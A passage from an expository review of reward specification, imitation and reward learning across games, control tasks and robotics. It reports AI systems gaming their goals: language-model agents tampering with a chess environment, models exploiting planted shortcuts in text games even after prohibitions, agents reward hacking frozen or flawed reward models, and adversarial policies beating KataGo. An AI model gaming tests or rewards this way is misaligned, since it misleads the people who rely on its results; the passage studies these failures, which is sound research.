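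AlphaGo searches ahead along promising lines of play, and the imitation network guided this search better than the network trained on wins, even though the latter was stronger. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans pick a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on wins concentrates on a single best move.

The version that DeepMind (2017) announced as AlphaGo Zero used no human games and began with random play. In each position it runs a search, which gives better move probabilities $\hat\pi$ than the network's own probabilities $p$. Once the game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the network to reduce

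$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \hat\pi(a)\log p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $v$ is the network's forecast of the result and the last term discourages large weights. The middle term is essentially the behavioural cloning loss, with the program's own search in place of the human expert. A better network makes the search stronger, so this expert keeps improving.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned only from self-play, with a network of the same architecture trained on human games. The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A larger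 version trained for 40 days and won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm plus human games and hand-designed features.

StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, is much harder to learn by self-play alone. Players choose among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their agent, AlphaStar, was better than 84% of ranked human players after training only to imitate recorded games. After 44 more days of training to win against a large pool of other agents, it was better than 99.8%. Its rating rose from an average of 3,699 to between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races it played.

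AlphaStar still needed the human data during this second stage. If an agent that fights well with ground units builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so the reward discourages aircraft before the agent can learn to use them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore penalized departures from the imitation policy, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following a strategy from a human game. Imitation helped the agent find ways to win, even though the win condition already defined success correctly.

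### Learning the reward from comparisons

Games also let researchers test reward learning, because they could hide the score from the agent, ask people what they preferred, and then check the result against the score.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The contractors needed only a one- or two-sentence description of each task.

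Seven Atari games were harder. With a simulated judge that always preferred the higher-scoring clip, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They eventually came close on Seaquest and Q\*bert, but never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. With 5,500 comparisons from people, results were usually similar to those with the simulated judge or slightly worse. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, which the game's score doesn't count.

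Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Most people can recognize a backflip, though it is unclear how to write a reward function for one. Reward learning worked well on this task because people could easily judge the outcome without a formal criterion.

The method did worse when the simulated judge gave all its feedback at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and there were no new comparisons to correct it as the agent's behaviour changed.

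*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) studied this failure more directly. Its agents first imitated an expert, then trained on a reward model that kept receiving new comparisons, mostly from a simulated judge. With only about 1,000 comparisons, this combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find by exploring, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

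Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found loopholes that raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. In these experiments, reward hacking persisted only when feedback had stopped. The same reward models had worked well while they were still receiving feedback, because judges could mark down each exploit soon after it appeared. This fits the theoretical result that regular revision can keep an incomplete proxy useful, provided that people can see what is going wrong, as Atari judges can within seconds.

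Human judges also introduced errors. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized dying, which the game's score does not. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, but agents trained on the resulting rewards got stuck in repetitive, useless behaviour. Even so, in most games human feedback worked about as well as a simulated judge that used the true score. It was clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better only in BeamRider.

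These experiments are now of historical interest, because a game that already keeps score doesn't need a learned reward. Developers applied the method to language models instead, where it became RLHF. For tasks with checkable answers, verifiable rewards have largely replaced learned ones. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined four open models, all trained with verifiable rewards for mathematics and coding. Some had also been trained with reward models on a wider range of tasks.

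Preference optimization has no comparable record in these games, since DPO appeared only in 2023. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, which resembles the condition under which reward learning failed in Atari. But it has no separate reward model for an agent to exploit, so we can't infer from the Atari results how it would have done.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels. This is the game from the earlier example, in which an agent learns to run right because the coin is always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles.

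Similar errors appeared in other games. In one maze, the reward was always a yellow line. When the agent later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so more training on the same mazes would not have settled it. In another maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for the chests. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

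In CoinRun, more varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins only within the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese was placed in a region around the top right corner during training, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on the task, and developers may not know in advance which features to vary.

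New rewards are not always necessary. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without any reward information. This approach still requires access to the new situations before the agent's behavior in them matters.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak opponents

Go programs have a different weakness, which also comes from gaps in their training. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat one fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

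The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into a position where a large ring of KataGo's stones can be captured. KataGo evaluates these positions incorrectly, and more search helps only a little. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. Human experts have learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

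An earlier attacker exploited the end of the game. A Go game ends when both players pass. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with, territory did not count if a few enemy stones were left inside it. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under these rules, then passed too and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training the attacker took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The rules were precise, but KataGo still misapplied them in positions that normal opponents don't create.

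In theory, an idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play seems to stop well short of this. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer added positions from the known attack to its training games. In the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against that attacker. Both defended programs could usually beat the attackers they had trained against, but they lost to new ones. The table lists some of the results and gives KataGo's search effort in positions per move.

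| Defence | New attacker | KataGo's search | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring capture | 4,096 | 97% | Under 14% |
| Extra positions in training | A new trick in which KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A variant of ring capture | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Another variant of ring capture | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

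The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which has a quite different design. It was also vulnerable to ring captures, so the network design is an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never face the moves that expose certain mistakes. AlphaStar's training pool included agents meant to find weaknesses in the main agents. This probably helped, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's games against human players did not measure how well it would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it.

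To a human, the variants of the ring attack look almost the same and are equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn each one separately. Its record against ordinary opponents did not reveal the problem, so a clear win condition does not ensure that people notice a weakness. Unlike the CoinRun agent, KataGo pursues the right goal even in the positions it plays terribly.

### Winning without playing the game

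Language models can fail in a way that KataGo can't. KataGo can only place stones or pass, but a language model working as an agent may have access to the computer that runs the game. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, told models to win against a strong chess engine. Some tampered with the game's environment instead of looking for better moves. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1 often did this by default, whereas GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

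The rules of chess are just as precise in this setting, but the instruction to win omits the requirement, which people take for granted, that the win come from playing chess. This omission matters only when an agent can act outside the game. How well a game is specified therefore depends on what the player can do as well as on the rules.

Training on verifiable rewards may make this behaviour more common. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings outside games, such as customer service and sales, in which a model could score well by doing something its users didn't intend. The later model did this more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. Part of the increase may reflect ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated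 tasks to cheat. The increase was smallest in a pair whose earlier model had already been trained to imitate the outputs of other reasoning models, so imitation may also pass on the behaviour. That pair's later training combined DPO with reinforcement learning, so their effects can't be separated.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on difficulty. It introduces Hack-Verifiable TextArena, a set of text games in which the model also has access to a simulated file system. The researchers plant shortcuts, such as a file containing the answer or a bug in the game's code, and a program records whether the model uses them, so no human or AI judge has to decide what counts as cheating.

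Five models each attempted three puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. Harder versions of Wordle, a word-guessing game, allowed fewer guesses, from six down to two. Harder versions of the Tower of Hanoi had more disks, and harder versions of a sliding-tile puzzle started from a more thoroughly shuffled board. For most models and games, the share of runs with a hack rose steadily with difficulty.

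The win condition was the same at every level, so vagueness about who won can't explain the increase. With an imperfect verifier, a harder task raises the hacked share of successes even if the model hacks no more often, but here the models hacked in a larger share of all runs. Longer puzzles give a model more steps in which to find a shortcut, but that would not explain an increase in Wordle, where the harder versions allow fewer guesses.

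All five models hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly prohibited hacks and unintended behaviour, but they did not stop entirely. Pressure to win had little effect, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked less when the prompt threatened to replace them if they lost. In a separate test with ten consecutive games of Wordle, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

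Across a wider set of 21 games, twelve models used a planted shortcut in an average of 17.2% of three-game runs, with rates ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Newer models have since replaced many of these. The rates also depend on the definition of a hack. The standard Wordle prompt invited models to use the file system and did not forbid opening other files, but the program counted opening the answer file as a hack. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident. Hacks are harder to excuse when they continued after an explicit prohibition, or when a model described the shortcut as cheating in its written reasoning before using it.

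### When winning depends on a partner

Self-play has so far succeeded only in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and the opponent's mistakes can only improve that result. A cooperative game offers no such guarantee, because a partner's unexpected move can hurt both players.

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor and score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide. An agent trained by self-play will settle on one side and score 1 with a copy of itself. But it is equally likely to settle on either side, so if 90% of people keep right, it scores 0.5 with people on average. An agent that imitates people, keeping right 90% of the time, scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$ with them. An agent trained to score well with that imitator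 as its partner always keeps right, and scores 0.9 with people.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found this pattern in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and a score. They used behavioural cloning to build a model of human play, then trained an agent with this model as its partner. Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the human model, they did significantly worse than the agent trained with it. An experiment with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. The agent trained with the human model did better mostly because it adapted to what the human was doing. Its advantage also depends on the quality of the human model. When the researchers used a planning algorithm instead of a trained agent, a human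 model helped only if it matched the planner's partner exactly.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete but need allies to win, even in the version without messages, where they can signal only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for this version through self-play, without any human data. Its play was incompatible with that of agents that had started from human games. The researchers concluded that Diplomacy probably has several stable ways to play, and that self-play alone may not find the one people use.

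A later system, Diplodocus, combines the two sources of information. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained an imitation policy $\pi_{\text{human}}$ on human games. They then rewarded the agent for good results but penalized it for drifting away from that policy. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best policy takes roughly the form

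$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{human}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected result of action $a$. This is the same algebra that underlies DPO, with the human policy as the reference model. Suppose people choose one move 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and the rarer move is better by 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent plays the rarer move about 23% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it plays it almost always. When two moves are equally good, the agent chooses between them in the same proportions as people do, which is how it keeps to human conventions.

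In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, from beginners to experts, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third.

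## How do they do in control tasks that are only partly specified?

Outcomes in control tasks, such as driving a car or moving a robot arm, are harder to specify than in games but easier than in open-ended advice. Sensors can measure collisions, travel time and energy use, but comfort, courtesy to other drivers and leaving the rest of a room undisturbed are hard to turn into numbers. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) lists eight kinds of outcome that matter in driving, from progress and collisions to passenger experience and effects on the world outside the car. Official measures such as miles per collision cover only two of the eight.

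The designer of a self-driving car can penalize sharp acceleration as a proxy for discomfort, but a passenger may also dislike a car that follows a truck too closely at a steady speed. Even with a good measure of each goal, the designer would have to combine the measures into one number. This requires deciding how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid one hard brake, and passengers, regulators and pedestrians will give different answers.

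### Driving rewards that score a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. For nine of the reward functions, they could calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashes a higher total. This happens when the reward for progress outweighs the penalty for crashing. If a full trip earns 100 points and a crash subtracts 20, a car that crashes halfway gets 30 and a parked car gets 0.

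The other two rewards failed a stricter test, which measures how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. Suppose a successful 10 km trip earns 100 and a trip that ends in a crash halfway totals −100. Driving then beats staying parked if more than half of all trips succeed, which allows a crash every 15 km. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the total for a crash would have to be about −10 million. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

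Small penalties have a practical purpose. If the penalty for crashing is large, an untrained policy that crashes constantly will learn not to move, because staying still scores better than driving badly. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value as the policy improves.

Collisions are one of the easiest parts of driving to measure, so these faults came from how designers weighted them. Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded particular ways of driving as well as outcomes. One penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

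Such faults can be hard to find by testing. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a flaw that made the autonomous car crash showed up on a nearly empty road with two human-driven cars, the kind of scene that simple measures of difficulty rated as easy. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found only one comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, a set of eight manual checks. One check is whether the reward encourages unwanted behaviour, which the review considers impractical to verify by hand in a task as complex as driving.

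Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) observed 30 people designing rewards this way in one-hour sessions. The participants count as experts, though most were graduate students and some were undergraduates. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and the goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

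When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of participants' final reward functions led to the right behaviour if optimized perfectly, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. One participant's reward function included −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under the full function was to stay at the water and drink forever. Most participants had ranked the states by how good they were and had not considered that the agent adds up its rewards over time.

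Trial and error also led people to discard good rewards. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard learning algorithm. In one case, the discarded reward scored 138,092 with a common algorithm, compared with 1,031 for the final one.

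This experiment's goal was a single number that a program could count, so vagueness can't explain the mistakes. Some faults in driving rewards probably have the same source, and clearer goals alone would not remove those faults.

### More capable agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each flawed reward, then scored them with a separate reward that represented the real goal.

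| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Sudden drop |
| Pandemic policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No drop |
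| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Sudden drop |
| Insulin dosing | Medical risk in place of total cost | Drop, but not sudden |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No drop |

In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. Small networks learned to merge with only a slight effect on other traffic. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so highway traffic didn't have to slow down. For example, 21 cars might all travel at 27 metres per second if the last one merged. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the other 20 can travel at 30, which raises the average across all 21 to 28.6 even though the stopped car's passengers never arrive.

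The most common failure in control tasks is that the agent does well on the specified part of the task at the expense of an unspecified part. This can be hard to anticipate. Results from smaller networks gave little warning of the sudden drops in true reward. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even when hacking occurred, so a positive correlation would not have ruled out hacking. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one. Each detector they report did poorly in at least one setting, scoring under 60% on a scale where guessing gives 50%.

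Besides network size, training time and fineness of control also mattered. When the proxy reward in Riverraid gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes predicts. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant.

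Two of the five drops are more debatable. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced medical risk but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because it raised the patient's expected costs. A patient with free insulin would probably prefer the larger network's treatment. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many signs of infection. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it could be politically unpopular. Whether these policies are misaligned depends on whose priorities the true reward represents. The researchers also chose the flaws, so we can't infer from five drops out of nine how often ordinary rewards fail.

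### Learning the reward from comparisons

People who can't write down everything they want might still be able to recognize it. In early experiments, simulated robots trained on rewards learned from human comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested harder tasks, including two in which a robot assists a person. A simulated judge compared a total of 52,326 pairs of behaviour examples, and the researchers checked each reward model on pairs it had not seen.

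| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with a robot arm | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding task shows how an accurate reward model can lead to a bad policy. In the training examples, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the rule "further back is better" predicted the judge's choices almost as well as "closer to the mouth is better". An agent trained on the learned reward moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward for this behaviour was 277, compared with only 124 for proper feeding, so the fault was in the learned reward and not in the agent's training.

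More comparisons of the same kind would not help much, because few of the examples show a spoon behind a head. The same problem occurs in CoinRun, except that here the confusion is in the reward itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

Tien and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward model's input leaves out something the judge cares about. When the input included the food on the spoon, the trained robot succeeded 97.3% of the time. When it didn't, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited input succeeded 99% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the reward model, which couldn't learn what the task was without information about the food.

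Scratching has more conditions: the robot has to touch the right place, move the point of contact and limit its force. Neither thousands of extra comparisons nor a larger reward model was enough to learn this combination. Performance improved greatly once the researchers specified one more part of the outcome by adding a signal that indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

A learned reward can also work for one agent and fail for the next. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch. With the number of comparisons held fixed, training the first agent more between rounds of comparisons made it run better but made the new agents do worse. They suspect that a well-trained first agent gives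 the judge mostly good running to compare, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

Ibarz and colleagues had seen frozen rewards fail in Atari games but had not studied what makes the failure more or less severe. In a small grid world, McKinney and colleagues prevented it by averaging five reward models, without changing the first agent's performance. Training the first agent for longer did not cause the same harm in the grid world, so the explanation may not apply to all tasks.

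### Safety rules that nobody wrote down

Comparisons can supply a part of the goal that a hand-written reward omits. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) simulated groups of users who wanted different things, such as running fast or slowly, but all avoided the same unsafe behaviour. They then gave an agent a new task whose reward didn't include safety.

One solution is to fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons and add it to the task reward. This model learns that users dislike unsafe behaviour, but it also learns their other goals, which may conflict with the new task. Lin and Brown instead learned a set of skills, each suited to one kind of user, and trained a second policy to choose among them. Every kind of user wants to avoid the unsafe behaviour, so any combination of the skills should be fairly safe.

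They learned the skills with reward learning and, separately, with contrastive preference learning, a form of preference optimization that raises the probability of the actions in the preferred example relative to those in the other. The table gives averages over six simulated control tasks. A task reward of 1 matches a method that knows the true safety rule, and a violation score of 1 matches an agent trained only on the task reward.

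| Method | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus one learned reward, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills from reward learning | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Skills from preference optimization | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| True safety rule provided | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The agent trained only on the task reward earned 46% more of it than the method that was given the safety rule, but it did so by breaking that rule. Both methods that learned skills from preferences removed nearly all of the violations with a small loss of task reward. Their results are too close to rank, and the comparison isn't quite fair because the simulated judge used a different formula to generate preferences for each method. Both also used reinforcement learning to choose among the skills, so the results don't show what preference optimization does alone.

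When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preference labels at random, safety worsened but task reward hardly changed. The task reward was written down, while the safety rule existed only in the labels, so the bad labels damaged safety in a way that the task score alone would not have shown.

### What copying an expert leaves open

Imitation needs no reward, but a record of what an expert did doesn't contain the reasons. For example, a car might learn from recordings of human drivers and be able to read its own speed. A stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later, so the rule "if stopped, stay stopped" predicts drivers' actions very well. A car that learned this rule could stop at a red light and never leave. Relying on something that accompanies the expert's decision but doesn't cause it is called causal confusion. The car would do better without its speed reading,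 since it would then have to use the traffic light. As Tien and colleagues recount, de Haan and colleagues found in 2019 that giving an imitation policy more information can make it perform worse.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, create a separate problem. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound on cloning errors counts how often the learner's action differs from the expert's. A learner almost never matches a steering angle exactly, so $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 and the bound says nothing useful. What matters is whether small errors shrink or grow. Let $x_t$ be a car's distance from the expert's path at step $t$ and $u_t$ the learner's steering, in a simplified system where

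$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + u_t .$$

With no steering, any deviation $x$ from the path shrinks by 10% per step. If the expert never leaves the path, the demonstrations show only that the steering $u$ is 0 when $x = 0$. A learner that always chooses $u = 0$ fits them perfectly and returns to the path after an error. A learner that steers by $u = 0.2x$ fits them equally well, but once it is off the path, $x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t$, so an error of one millimetre grows to almost 14 metres in 100 steps.

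Recordings of an expert recovering from small disturbances can distinguish these two learners, but more demonstrations of perfect driving can't. As with the older bounds, a more precise goal would not help, because the missing information is about how to act off the path.

### Picking the best of many actions

Many recent robot systems do some of their optimization while the robot is running. The policy proposes several actions and a verifier picks one. This takes less compute than retraining, but it favours actions that the verifier overrates.

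*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured the effect in simulation, starting with a policy trained by imitation. At each step, the planner made 256 random variations on the policy's next 20 actions, scored them with a reward learned from comparisons, and executed the first action of their weighted average. Searching harder meant giving more weight to the plans with the highest scores. The planner could predict the results of each plan exactly, so the scores were the main source of error.

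One task was to open a drawer. A policy that imitated ten scripted demonstrations succeeded in all ten test runs. Hard search with the true reward also succeeded every time and earned a higher return. But hard search failed in all 20 runs when it used a reward learned from 300 comparisons made by one of the researchers. The robot pulled about 10 cm short of the handle.

These human labels did very well on the usual checks. They matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide, and the resulting reward model was the most accurate on new pairs of any in the experiments. The problem was the 55 pairs that the person had marked as too close to call. When Bakshi and Bose used the true ranking for all 300 pairs, including those 55, the drawer opened in six of ten runs. When they used it only for the pairs that the person had decided, the drawer never opened. The planner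 has to choose among nearly identical plans, so it depends on the comparisons that people find hardest. High agreement on clear cases is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimize.

Bakshi and Bose also prove a bound that helps explain why a larger choice can be worse. If the verifier's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$ across $N$ candidates, then picking the top one guarantees only that

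$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{predicted gain} - \sigma_e\sqrt{N-1},$$

where both gains are relative to the average candidate. If scores follow a bell curve, the predicted gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is much slower than $\sqrt{N-1}$. Going from 30 candidates to 75 raises the predicted gain by about 13% and the possible error by about 60%. This is the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

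Search with a learned reward sometimes helped. In the window-opening task, it improved the robot's performance with every amount of training data. In the drawer task, collecting half of the comparisons from the planner's own attempts raised success from 11 of 20 runs to 8 of 10, and the average return by about two thirds. When the planner picked the best of $N$ single actions, using a verifier trained on 500 comparisons did worse than no selection once $N$ reached 16, but using one trained on 2,000 helped at every $N$.

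*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on a larger modern policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In 60 simulated tasks, the robot had to move household objects without breaking rules, such as not touching a person's hand. The verifier simulated each candidate action and scored it, weighting safety and progress equally. The researchers added errors to this simulation, for example by making the robot arm respond too strongly or too weakly to commands.

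Over all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 with a perfect verifier raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut violations from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the flawed verifiers, safe completion rose only to 47.0% and violations fell only to 9.1%. Extra candidates still helped on average, but most of the reduction in violations disappeared.

Results in some individual settings got worse as $N$ rose. In a group of tasks near people, with a verifier that simulated an over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% as $N$ rose from 30 to 75. In a banana-placing task with an under-responsive simulated arm, violations rose from 40% to 80% as $N$ rose from 5 to 50, although every episode still completed the task.

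Khattar and colleagues displayed these settings because they showed larger effects, so they are not typical. They also involve few episodes. Safe completions fell from 41 to 35 out of 50, and violations rose from 4 to 8 out of 10. The fall in safe completions was similar, from 77% to 64%, with 18 repetitions of each task instead of 10. But the verifier's predicted reward fell too, so that case isn't clearly reward hacking.

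The banana result resembles the stopped car on the ramp because the robot completes the visible goal but breaks a constraint. Here, however, the constraint was part of the score. Violations could occur because the flawed simulation didn't predict them or because predicted progress outweighed them. To isolate the first cause, the researchers used one set of saved decisions and allowed only actions that the verifier predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Specifying the constraint was not enough when the verifier couldn't predict which actions would violate it.

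Choosing at random among high-scoring actions, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, reduced the damage somewhat. With the under-responsive arm and 75 candidates, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. It helped less when the errors were in the predicted positions of objects, and no single degree of randomness was best for every type of error.

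## What happens when the same game poses both clear and vague goals?

Chess and driving differ in far more than how well their outcomes are specified. Minecraft, a video game in which players explore, mine and build in a world made of blocks, allows a more controlled comparison. From 2019, researchers ran contests called MineRL Diamond, in which AI agents had to obtain a diamond. In 2021 and 2022, some of the same organizers used the same software for another contest, BASALT, which had four tasks defined only by short written descriptions.

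### Two contests in one world

In the Diamond contest, a program rewards the agent the first time it obtains each of twelve items, from 1 point for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. The agent sees a small image of its surroundings and a list of what it carries, acts 20 times a second, and has 15 minutes of game time (Kanervisto, Milani et al., 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). Everything up to a stone pickaxe is worth 99 points, and a complete run is worth 1,571.

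The BASALT tasks have no reward. Depending on the task, an agent must find a cave, build a "beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture of it, pen two animals of the same kind next to a village house, or build a new house in the style of the village without harming the village. Some of these goals are vaguer than others. Whether an agent is standing in a cave is close to a yes-or-no question, and a program could count the animals in a pen, but nobody has a formula for judging whether a waterfall is beautiful.

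The organizers supplied recordings of people doing each task. *BEDD*, by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, describes the released set of 13,928 videos, which total 361 hours. Players took an average of one minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house. Teams could learn from these recordings, collect other kinds of human feedback or write code instead.

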